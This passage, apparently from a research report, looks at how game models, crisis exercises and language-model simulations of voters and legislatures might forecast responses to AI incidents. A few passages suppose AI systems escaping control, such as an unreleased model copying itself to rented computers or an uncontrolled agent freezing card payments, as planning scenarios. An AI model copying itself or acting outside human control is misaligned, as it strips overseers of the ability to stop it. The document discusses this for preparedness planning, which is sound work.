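The two models use different units, so only the signs of their results can be compared. They suggest that it would be useful to ask people after an incident whether they have stopped using AI or become choosier about which AI they use. In the trust experiments described earlier, one AI's failure damaged trust in other AIs, which gives some reason to expect that people will stop using AI.

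The media model also has some support from real cases. In May 2024 a Google search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The story spread through social media and then the press, and Google adjusted the feature without a regulator having to step in. But the mistake was easy to understand and embarrassing for Google, which isn't true of most safety problems.

### Results that depend on assumed payoffs

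Alalawi and colleagues found that regulators in the basic model always do better by not enforcing the rules, however large the fine for developers. Regulators receive the same funding either way, and enforcement costs them money. This result holds however small the cost of enforcement, but it depends entirely on the assumption about funding. A real regulator may have a legal duty to act, or a director who wants to avoid blame for a disaster.

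The researchers tried two changes to the model. In one, governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This can lead to a cycle in which regulators enforce the rules while there are offenders to catch, developers become safe, enforcement no longer earns rewards, and unsafe developers return. In the other, users trust AI only if regulators have a good reputation. Trust, enforcement and safe development can then persist together if the cost of enforcement is set at 0.5, but not if it is set at 5. Nobody has measured which figure is more realistic, so it is unclear from the model whether the second change would work in practice.

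Journalists may also need a reason to investigate. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added commentators who gain reputation from being right about AI systems and lose it from being wrong, and also ran the game with language models as players. For a commentator, the gain from investigating is:

Gain = share of users who follow commentators × chance of being wrong without investigating × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) − cost of investigating

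If the chance of being wrong is 50% and the reward and penalty are both 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile only if more than half of users follow commentators. If it costs 5, it isn't worthwhile even if all users follow them. This may be a problem for advanced AI, where an investigation can require technical experts and access to a company's records, whereas anyone on the street can see a crashed robotaxi.

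Even good reporting may not keep developers behaving safely for long. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that once most developers were safe, users stopped paying for reliable media, and unsafe developers took advantage until users began checking again. With the same payoffs, the populations cycled like this if 50% of developers were safe at the start, but ended with no safe developers and no users if 45% were. With a different set of payoffs, 38.6% of the more than one million starting points they tried ended that way. A forecaster would therefore need to know the current share of safe developers quite precisely, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

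In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model trust as checking AI less often. Users can start by checking every time, then check only occasionally after several good experiences. Universal adoption of safe AI without checking is stable only if the penalty for unsafe AI is larger than the extra cost of safety. When the penalty was too small, the outcome depended on the cost of checking. Developers kept building safe AI when the cost was low, and a moderate cost led to cycles. When the cost was high, users stopped checking and later abandoned AI.

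None of these models includes an incident as an event. The example above simply changes the share of users who trust AI and calculates what follows. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for people seeing only some incidents, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future research. A round of the game also has no fixed length in days or months, so a forecaster couldn't use even a correct model to predict whether a change would come before a deadline.

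### What people did in an AI race

Researchers can test such models by having people play the game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and brought a higher immediate payoff. But it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

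The researchers had predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. In analyses they had not planned in advance, people were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one, and falling behind seemed to encourage unsafe choices.

This result is hard to reconcile with evolutionary models. In its main setting, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices 98.0% of the time at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which studies how language models play such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the general pattern of people's choices by assuming that payoffs have much less influence on copying and that players switch strategy at random more often. But they chose those settings after seeing the data, so the match is not a successful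 prediction.

If AI companies behave like the participants, a larger fine after an incident might affect a company's behavior less than a rival's decision to slow down. A forecaster could look at whether the company is ahead or behind, and what its competitors did after their own incidents. But the participants were playing a short game for themselves, while company executives answer to a board and may face lawsuits.

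### Which reports a regulator handles first

Regulators may also receive more reports than they can handle, and then their choice of which to read first affects the response. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, began by projecting how many incidents there might be. The OECD's monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The researchers extended the trend to 2030 in three scenarios:

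- more than 2,500 a month if AI adoption goes unchecked;
- around 1,000 a month if growth is moderate;
- fewer than in 2024 if regulation is strong.

The researchers gave no probabilities for their scenarios. The OECD monitor now records about 30 incidents a day, or roughly 900 a month, which is already close to the middle projection for 2030. But the OECD changed its method in November 2024, just after the researchers' data ended, so the comparison may provide little evidence about AI itself.

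The researchers then simulated a supervisor with enough staff and money for only half of the expected work. Each month it received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. Each report had a cost to handle, a potential damage and an accessibility between 0 and 1, meaning how easily people could run into the problem or exploit it. Its priority score was:

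Priority = ln(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

For example, a common problem with an accessibility of 0.7 and potential damage of 150 scores 4.7. An obscure flaw with an accessibility of 0.3 and potential damage of 1,000 scores 5.7, so the supervisor would handle it first. The researchers compared four policies, running each 100 times.

| Policy | Average potential damage of handled reports | Average cost per report |
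|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 |
| Random order | 205 | 8.2 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 |
| High priority, spread across types of risk | 458 | 9.7 |

The policy also affected which reports came in afterwards. In a second part of the simulation, people reported more if the supervisor handled a larger share of their reports than they expected, and less if it handled a smaller share. To take invented figures, if experts' willingness to report grew by 3% a month and ordinary users' fell by 3% a month, experts would be about twice as willing to report after a year, even if the two groups started out equal.

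When the supervisor put high-priority reports first, experts reported more and ordinary users less. Security problems became rarer, but problems with content moderation and user experience returned. Someone looking only at the supervisor's files might think users' problems had been solved, because fewer people were reporting them.

Much of this follows from the researchers' assumptions. They gave experts' reports much higher potential damage than users' reports, so a policy that puts damaging problems first was bound to favour experts. They also assumed that handling a report makes similar problems rarer. They got similar results when they applied two of the policies to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations with toxic content, but this tested only how the policies sort reports. Past conversations can't show whether people stop reporting when a regulator ignores them. Records of complaints to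 a real regulator could show this if researchers compared how often people reported again after getting a reply and after getting none.

### How a crisis exercise runs

In a tabletop exercise, participants sit around a table and act out their response to an imaginary crisis. The organisers write a scenario and assign roles, such as minister or company executive. A facilitator describes the situation and the participants discuss what to do. The organisers may add new information during the discussion. Afterwards everyone discusses what was difficult.

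The largest series of exercises on AI crises is probably Infinite Potential, run by the American research organisation RAND. Participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. Each scenario combines an urgent crisis with a sign that AI is about to transform the world, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the committee must recommend a response.

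RAND ran these two-hour exercises 52 times in about a year, using nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the team. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 hours playing in total, which implies an average of at least 13 people per exercise. The number of runs per scenario is small. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is based on four runs.

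Another scenario, Viral Uplift, involved a biological crisis that AI had made possible. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a summary of RAND's report, participants concluded that they probably could not stop advanced AI capabilities from spreading. They consistently chose to invest in resilience instead, including medical countermeasures and better threat detection. This fits the concern that an AI-assisted pandemic would lead mostly to policies against pandemics.

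The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a full-day exercise in spring 2025. Participants came from government, universities and business, and some worked in smaller groups, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

### What exercises reveal

Exercises are good at exposing practical problems that a poll or forecast would miss, such as confusion over what caused an incident. In an exercise based on the frozen card payments, the players would have to decide whether the cause was a software fault, a foreign attack or an AI agent that nobody controlled. Each answer would put a different agency in charge, and the players might have to choose before anyone knew which was right.

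Officials may also depend on the company for the facts. In the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), governments relied on whatever information the developer chose to share. The Philadelphia police were in the same position over Claude's false tip. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers.

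Players can also discover that nobody has the authority to carry out their decision, or that carrying it out would take too long. In the European exercises, governments needed to cooperate because the models and the risks crossed borders, but international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The kill switch bill that followed the Hugging Face incident was an attempt to fill such a gap. An exercise held a year earlier might have drawn attention to the gap before the incident.

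Players sometimes want an option that does not exist yet. After the Viral Uplift exercises, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed new capabilities, such as monitoring the spread of AI models and earlier warning of outbreaks, along with playbooks for using them. If governments adopt such playbooks, the exercises will have changed the response they were meant to study. In Kingdon's terms, the playbooks are probably ready proposals that could be adopted when a policy window opens.

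### Why choices in an exercise are not probabilities

Suppose players recommend shutting down an AI model in three out of four runs. Even if the four runs were a random sample of all possible runs, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%. That rate would also only measure how often similar players choose a shutdown in the same scenario, so the result does not imply a 75% probability that a real government would shut the model down.

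The bigger problem is that the exercise differs from a real crisis in ways that more runs can't fix. The organisers decide what the players know and may suggest some options more strongly than others. The players don't risk losing an election or a campaign donor over a choice they make in a two-hour game. They may also know far more about AI than the officials who would be in charge. A committee's recommendation also isn't a decision, because the president can ignore it.

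Exercises could provide better evidence about what affects a response. Organisers could randomly give half of the groups a scenario in which the developer confirms that its AI was responsible, and leave the cause uncertain for the other half. If the first half recommended restrictions on AI much more often, that would be some evidence that early attribution affects the response. Each group would count as one observation, however many people were in it, so a convincing result might need dozens of groups.

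For now, a forecaster can use exercises to check a list of possible responses. If experienced officials keep choosing something that isn't on the list, the forecaster should add it, then estimate its probability from other evidence.

### Preparing without predicting

Some researchers think governments should rely less on prediction. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The country prepared for influenza, but its plans did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. The British risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year, which could exclude many AI disasters.

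Their alternative is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in many crises, without estimating how likely each one is. For example, officials can work out who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would let that agency shut the model down.

The method has three steps. Planners first collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, Mengesha and colleagues varied whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval, which gives eight combinations. They varied other factors for biological threats, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power, and ended up with 28 scenarios.

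Planners then rate each government capability in each scenario. They ask whether it would be relevant, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also grade how much it would help and how much it would harm others. Finally, they choose a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might consider only the worst cases.

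In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that all but one of the 13 would generally need preparation before a crisis. Mobilising government institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most ranking rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while restricting the deployment of AI systems qualified in 32%. The researchers consider the rankings tentative because at most two people rated each capability.

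The method still involves some prediction. Suppose one capability would help in 20 of the 28 scenarios and another would help in the other eight. Counting scenarios favours the first. But if there were an 80% chance that the next crisis would be one of those eight, the government would be four times as likely to need the second. Treating all scenarios equally is therefore a judgement about what to prepare for. The choice of scenarios can also skew the result. In an American planning exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism too. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that planners should at least disclose how they chose their scenarios.

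Governments may not be willing to pay for the capabilities. American voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, and much of the preparation for AI crises would be even less visible than a flood wall. However, the researchers' first recommendations are cheap. They suggest deciding in advance which institution leads in each type of crisis, and checking whether officials have working contacts at AI companies and in allied governments. A forecaster could look up whether a government has done either. If it has done neither, the forecaster can fairly safely predict a slow and confused first week, whatever the incident.

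## Simulating publics and legislatures with language models

Recruiting people for polls, expert panels and crisis exercises takes time and money. Only about 0.5–2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. A language model can produce a thousand answers in minutes, so some researchers now use models to imitate voters or legislators. A forecaster could describe the frozen card payments to a simulated public and a simulated Congress before any such incident happened. But simulations have been accurate mostly on questions that real people have already answered many times, whereas an incident raises new ones.

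### How a silicon sample works

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model generates when told to answer as people with given characteristics. *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes a method in which researchers give the model a real person's demographic and political traits and ask it to answer as that person. The prompt might describe a 62-year-old Republican woman in Ohio who did not go to college, then ask whether the government should be able to shut down an AI model in an emergency. The researchers repeat this for everyone in the sample and count the answers.

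Researchers can have the model output a single answer or a probability for each answer. Suppose it assigns a Democrat a 60% chance of supporting the shutdown power and a Republican a 40% chance. If it outputs only the more likely answer each time, every simulated Democrat supports the power and every simulated Republican opposes it, which widens the gap between the parties from 20 points to 100. In a sample with equal numbers of each, total support is 50% either way, so a researcher who checked only the total would not notice the wider gap.

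Some researchers give the model much more than demographics, such as a person's answers to earlier surveys, and call the result a digital twin. One team used a two-hour interview with each person, and its simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again.

An agent simulation gives each simulated person a memory and lets them interact. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates elections and parliaments this way. Each simulated voter chooses a party, sees the totals and a reminder of their earlier choice, and votes again. Simulated legislators discuss a bill in committee, bargain with officials over its budget, hear from interest groups and vote.

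### Early results

The idea became popular in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, an early language model, to imitate thousands of people from a long-running American election survey. The model's answers matched how those people voted about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. This was impressive for the time, but presidential votes are among the easiest answers to predict, because most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate.

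Another early result, more relevant to AI incidents, comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 simulate 70 survey experiments in which people read different messages. The simulated effects of the messages correlated strongly with the real ones (0.91 after adjustment), as Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. Hewitt and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high for unpublished experiments, so the model wasn't simply remembering the results.

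A high correlation between predicted and actual effects shows that a model can rank messages by how well they work, but not that the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is three times the actual effect. The ranking is enough for a campaigner choosing between two slogans, but a forecaster who wants to know whether an incident will move national opinion by two points or six also needs the size to be accurate.

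### Familiar and new questions

Verasight, an American polling company, has published a series of comparisons between simulated and real answers. The errors depend heavily on the question.

| Question | Typical gap between simulated and real answers |
|---|---|
| Approval of Donald Trump | About 4 points |
| Attitudes to immigration | 11.3 points |
| Familiar questions in a later study | About 2 points |
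| Newer or lower-profile questions in the same study | Up to 12.8 points |

The first two figures come from *Synthetic Sampling Report II* by Morris, Leff and Enns, which compared a model's answers with those of 1,500 adults. A newer model and more information about each person did not reliably improve the answers, and sometimes made them worse. In the later study, adding more simulated people barely helped either, which is unsurprising because a larger sample reduces random error but not a mistake the model makes about everyone.

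Simulated respondents also seem to answer "don't know" too rarely. Olson Zaltman's *The limits of synthetic research data* reports that 29% of people in an earlier Verasight survey said they didn't know whether towns should enact restrictive zoning laws, while none of the simulated respondents did. After an unfamiliar kind of AI failure, many people will have no opinion yet. Most of the recent rise in pessimism about AI matched a fall in the share of Americans with no opinion, and a silicon sample in which everyone has an opinion can't reproduce such a change.

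Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. But Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and make especially large errors about some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports that one synthetic platform's results closely matched those of seven online panels of real people. Researchers led by the London School of Economics and New York University made the comparison, using answers from 7,755 people in Britain. The platform may be better than the ones Verasight and Pew tested, or the questions may have been easier. Matching a panel at one moment doesn't show that a platform can predict how opinion will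 change after an event. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) found that accuracy depends on the subject and type of question. In its comparison with 2,000 adults, simulated answers came closest to real ones on political topics but still failed to reproduce the patterns in the real answers.

### Fourteen Senate races

Most tests use questions whose answers the model could have read during training. Verasight instead recorded its simulated results for the November 2026 elections five weeks before the vote. It created 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 competitive Senate races and asked a version of GPT-6 how likely each voter was to support each candidate.

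| | Simulated voters | Average of real polls from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. Part of each error is a lean that all 14 races share, and removing it leaves errors of about 6 points for the simulation (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5 for the polls. So the simulation was not much worse than the polls at telling which races would be closer. With only 14 races, the difference could easily be luck.

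This is still a fairly generous test. Verasight matched its simulated voters to the 2024 election results and to Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, so much of the information came from real people. Forecasters have no equivalent of the previous election to use for an AI incident. The simulation was also least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups have weaker ties to a party, and a forecaster would most want to know their reactions to an incident.

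### Predicting one person's answers

A simulation can get national percentages right while being wrong about most individuals, if the mistakes cancel out. Ku and colleagues tested individual predictions with a 2024 survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan. They gave language models each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, then asked the models to predict that person's answers to 14 others.

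| Method | Exact answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choose the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Statistical model using only demographics | 47.0% |
| Best language model | 52.1% |
| Statistical model trained on about 960 other people's answers | 58.3% |

Demographics alone were almost useless for predicting people's answers, but their other answers helped. The language model did fairly well given that it had no training examples from the survey, but its prompt included the share of the population that had given each answer. Someone would have to run a poll to get those figures for a question about an incident that had just happened.

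The models predicted best on subjects closely tied to party, such as which party would most improve welfare (67% correct on average). They did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, where they got 23% correct and the trained statistical model got 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models evasive on such a sensitive subject. A model could also be evasive when imitating people who are furious with the company that built it, so a simulation of an AI incident should use models from several developers.

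*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers a wider range of subjects. Its 19 preregistered studies compared a representative American panel with digital twins of its members, sometimes using material new to both. The twins gave the same answers as their human counterparts 75% of the time, but the correlation between their answers was low. This can happen when most people agree. If 80% of people support safety tests for AI, twins that always answer in favor will be right 80% of the time without identifying any of the other 20%.

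### Exaggerated differences between groups

Legislators pay attention to particular groups of voters, so a forecaster may care more about how Republicans react to an incident than about the national average. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested how well four language models predicted American social attitudes and values in 63 countries. It compared them with a table of the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the best model tied with the table. On the international ones, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

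The models also overstated how well a person's group predicts their opinions. Americans' political leanings explain about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence they have in banks, but in the simulated answers, politics explained up to about 67%. When Chen and colleagues used the models to decide which group a campaign should target, the models inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and chose the wrong group in at least half of cases, and larger models were no better.

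Pew's digital twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). In the Senate test, by contrast, most of the simulated differences were in the right direction but too small. This may be partly because Verasight asked for probabilities, and averaging these avoids turning a 60% chance into a certainty. But Chen and colleagues used both single answers and probabilities, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

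Exaggerating party differences could be a serious problem when simulating opinion on AI policy. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats want government tests for AI programs. A simulation that relied on party stereotypes might show Republicans rejecting tests after an incident because they usually dislike regulation, and a forecaster would then wrongly predict a partisan fight.

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found signs of such stereotypes. They also found that reordering the facts about a person could change the overall result by ten points or more. Few incidents are likely to move real opinion that much. If a forecaster runs a simulation with and without news of an incident, and adding the news also changes the layout of the prompt, the layout could account for the incident's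 apparent effect.

### Predicting legislators' votes

Simulating a legislature has some advantages over simulating the public. Legislators are fewer, they have long public records, and researchers can check the simulation against their votes. Language models can also use the text of a bill, while ideal-point models use only past votes. A language model might therefore predict that a bill to slow AI development would appeal to progressive Democrats and populist Republicans but not to the moderates of either party.

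*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) gave language models short descriptions of the Parliament's members and asked how each would vote. The predictions had a weighted F1 score of about 0.79, where 1 is perfect and both false positives and false negatives lower the score.

Whether 0.79 is good depends on how well votes can be predicted without the simulation. In a hypothetical parliament where members vote with their party 90% of the time, anyone who knew the parties' positions could predict 90% of votes correctly without a language model. The simulation is more useful if it can predict the parties' positions before they announce them, or identify which members will vote against their party.

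*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2025) simulates members of the US Congress, giving each a profile from Wikipedia. The simulated legislators consider their district and party, and some follow leading colleagues. Li and colleagues tested the system on House of Representatives votes since 2021 and reported better results than earlier methods. Onami and colleagues object that the system leaves out most of what happens before a vote, including committee work, amendments and negotiations with interest groups.

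This objection matters a great deal for AI bills because most of them never get a vote. A forecaster could have predicted how each member would vote on the kill switch bill without knowing whether there would be a vote.

PoliticalSim includes these earlier stages but relies on assumptions about them. Its legislators with a constituency give 70% of the weight to local interests and 30% to their party's position. Onami and colleagues chose these weights, and nobody has measured them. A simulated legislature with the weights reversed might pass different laws. The 100 bills are fictional, so the models can't have learned their outcomes in training, but there are also no real outcomes to compare with the simulated ones. In the simulated national elections, the program gives voters the previous election's results and adjusts their usual party loyalties towards those results. A simulation may therefore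 come close to the next election's results mostly by repeating the previous ones.

### PolicyCast and the fate of 99 bills

PolicyCast is the most relevant test for AI policy so far. Le, Bui and colleagues built it from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses for *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). Given information about a policy, language models predict whether it will pass, whom it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose.

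For passage, the researchers used 99 bills, of which legislatures had adopted 38 and rejected or dropped 61. Always predicting failure would be right for 62% of them, so the researchers used a stricter measure:

Balanced accuracy = (share of adopted bills predicted correctly + share of failed bills predicted correctly) / 2

Always predicting failure scores only 0.5, because it gets every failed bill right and every adopted bill wrong.

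| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill was in the US Congress | 0.86 |
| Bill text | 0.80 |
| Bill text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Discussion among eight simulated participants, then a summary | 0.96 |

A language model that had read the bill was worse at predicting whether it would become law than a rule that ignored the bill's contents. The rule works because Congress enacts few AI bills. Of the 558 the researchers found in recent Congresses, only 14 (2.5%) became law. But the rule gives every bill in Congress the same forecast, so it can't help decide whether the kill switch bill or the SAFE AI Act is more likely to become law.

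Adding earlier events raised the score to 0.89, but this is weak evidence that language models can use news of an incident to predict laws. The data included no earlier events for 64% of the bills, so the whole improvement came from about 36 bills. Because each adopted bill is worth about 0.013 on the scale, two or three bills could account for the lead over the simple rule.

Some of the events may also contain hindsight. In a check of 50 policies, 229 of the events came from analyses published after the date of the bill. Someone explaining a law after it has passed will mention the scandal that seems to have led to it, and is less likely to mention scandals that did not lead to a law. If a model's input includes the Grok images from such an account, their inclusion is a hint that they mattered.

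The score of 0.96 is even less reliable, because 64% of the bills date from before the models finished training, and the training data may include what happened to those bills. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the passage results are not a fully controlled test of forecasting.

### One prompt or many agents

An obvious way to simulate the politics of an AI bill is to create a separate agent for each group, such as chipmakers, AI companies and civil rights organisations. Le and colleagues compared this with asking one model about all the groups in a single prompt. They tested both methods on 153 policies and 34 types of group, and scored predictions of who would gain or lose on a scale where 1 is perfect.

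| Model | One prompt for all groups | A separate agent for each group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Every model did better with one prompt covering all the groups than with separate agents. A single prompt lets the model compare the groups and take into account, for example, that a subsidy for one company hurts its rival. Scores changed by at most 0.02 when the separate agents could read one another's answers and revise their own. The answers treated as correct came from another language model's reading of expert analyses, so they are an imperfect standard.

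Examples of past policies helped more reliably than detailed descriptions of the groups. Adding 16 examples improved the scores in eight of nine comparisons, while a longer description of what each group does, wants and fears lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.61 to 0.45. On a simpler task with 12 broad categories, a small model trained on past cases scored 0.85, while the best of the much larger models without that training scored 0.67. A forecaster with a limited budget would probably do better to collect good records of past responses than to write detailed descriptions of each group.

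### Proposals that work because somebody names them

Agent simulations look most convincing when the agents argue and change their positions. To test whether the arguments mattered, Le and colleagues took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted another agent's proposal. They restarted each agent from the same point and changed only the messages it received.

| What the agent heard | Share that took the proposed action |
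|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The full proposal, with arguments | 35.5% |
| Only that the action was an available option | 40.5% |

Arguing for the action had no detectable effect beyond that of naming it. Naming it alone worked slightly better, but the difference could be chance. The result isn't completely unrealistic, because somebody in a real legislature also has to raise an idea before others can adopt it. But real politicians have usually heard of the main options, and they don't adopt a moratorium just because somebody mentions one.

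Giving simulated legislators a list of possible responses to an incident is risky. If the list includes a pause in AI development, some of them will choose it, and the researcher may mistake the effect of the list for an effect of the incident. Organisers of crisis exercises can influence human players in the same way, but researchers using language models can measure the problem cheaply by running the simulation again with different lists.

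Instructions can change the results just as much. In a simulation of the 2022 American export controls on advanced chips, agents formed 77 coalitions, and none included both American and Chinese members. When the researchers asked agents to include a partner from the opposing side, 37 of 72 coalitions included one. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of how likely the two countries are to cooperate after an AI disaster.

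### Wargames with models and human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models simulating teams of players in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses were broadly similar to the experts' overall, but the models differed significantly in which actions they chose and could be more aggressive. The results also depended on the model and on whether it made the decision directly or first simulated a discussion.

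In the simulated discussions, the players agreed with one another to a degree that Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Even extreme personalities made no significant difference, so a team of pacifists chose much the same actions as a team of aggressive sociopaths. A real government's response to an AI incident may depend on whether someone like Hawley or someone like Thune is in charge, and these simulations would miss that.

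Le and colleagues note from earlier research that language models commonly drift towards agreement when they talk to one another. In their own tests, letting agents talk didn't reliably improve the predictions. When agents sent messages to chosen recipients for 20 rounds, overall accuracy rose slightly, but mainly because more agents switched to whichever answer was most common. In a more adversarial debate, only 4% of answers changed. Neither pattern is much like a legislature, where members often remain divided but a few change position after a deal.

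Simulations can still suggest possible responses. If several models playing the National Security Council all cut off a cloud provider in the first hour, officials might want to check whether they have the power to do that. For the same reasons that apply to human exercises, a forecaster shouldn't treat the share of simulated teams that cut off the provider as the probability that the real council would.

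### When the model already knows the outcome

When a language model is tested on past events, its training data may include the outcomes. Suppose a model released in late 2026 "predicts" that Britain would respond to the Grok images by bringing an existing offence into force. That answer may be an inference from British law as it stood in January, or it may come from February news reports in the training data. The model's explanation can't show which, because a model can produce a good argument for an answer it has memorized.

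Researchers usually try to prevent this by choosing a model whose training data ended before the event, but the official end date isn't always reliable. Le and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, whose data supposedly ended in September 2021, six questions about events from 2023 onwards. Four of its answers contained a term specific to what had happened, and five did in a repeat run. Some of these could be good guesses, but the result is a reason to test each model with questions about events after its official end date.

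Removing obvious clues from the prompt helps only a little. Le and colleagues deleted phrases such as "signed into law", but a bill's description can still show whether it passed, for example by mentioning the agency that now enforces it. Researchers could also change the names and details of an incident so that the model doesn't recognise it. If the predictions get much worse, the model was probably relying on memory, although the changes may also have removed something that mattered, such as Elon Musk's reputation.

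Leakage is easy to overlook because the simulations sound realistic. Le and colleagues report that a review of 35 studies using language models as social agents found 15 that had judged them only by whether they seemed plausible. An example from PolicyCast shows why plausibility isn't enough. In a simulation of a federal programme to give researchers access to computing power, agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other. The proposals were plausible, but the two companies had contributed to the programme separately, and the records show no such partnership.

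### A fair test for responses to AI incidents

Testing a simulation on future incidents avoids most of these problems. Researchers could publish the model version, the prompts and the outcomes they intend to predict before an incident happens. When one became public, they would give the model only the first day's news reports and record its forecasts before looking at any polls or official responses. They would check the public opinion forecasts by polling real people with the same wording, and again a month later. Hearings, laws and product withdrawals would take longer to count.

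They would also need to decide how many of the simulated people had heard of the incident, because putting the news in every prompt creates a public in which everyone is paying attention. The table uses the real change in Quinnipiac's polls around the Hugging Face incident (55% expected more harm in March and 53% in September). It also uses an invented simulation, in which news of the incident raises the figure by 12 points, and an invented estimate that 30% of people noticed the incident.

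| Forecast for September | Share expecting more harm | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change since March | 55% | 2 points |
| Simulation, everyone hears the news | 67% | 14 points |
| Simulation, 30% hear the news | 58.6% | 5.6 points |

Forecasting no change does best, although it requires no model. Any simulation of public opinion should have to beat that forecast over many incidents, including some after which opinion moved. A simulation of lawmaking should have to beat the legislature's base rate, and a simulation of votes should have to beat the assumption that members will follow their parties.

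To measure the effect of an incident, researchers could simulate the same people twice, with and without the news. If the model overstates concern about AI by ten points in both runs, subtracting one result from the other removes the error. A third run with unrelated bad news of the same length, such as a plane crash, would show how much of the change came from adding something alarming to the prompt. Researchers should also repeat all three runs with the facts in a different order. If reordering changes the result by ten points and the incident changes it by three, the simulation hasn't shown an effect.

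The test would need dozens of incidents, and robotaxi crashes, outages and chatbot scandals are frequent enough to supply them within a year or two. But these events are fairly familiar, and a simulation that passed on them might still fail on new kinds of incident. The Verasight comparisons show how quickly accuracy can fall when the question is new. Researchers could check for this by scoring the first incident of each new type separately from those that resemble earlier cases.
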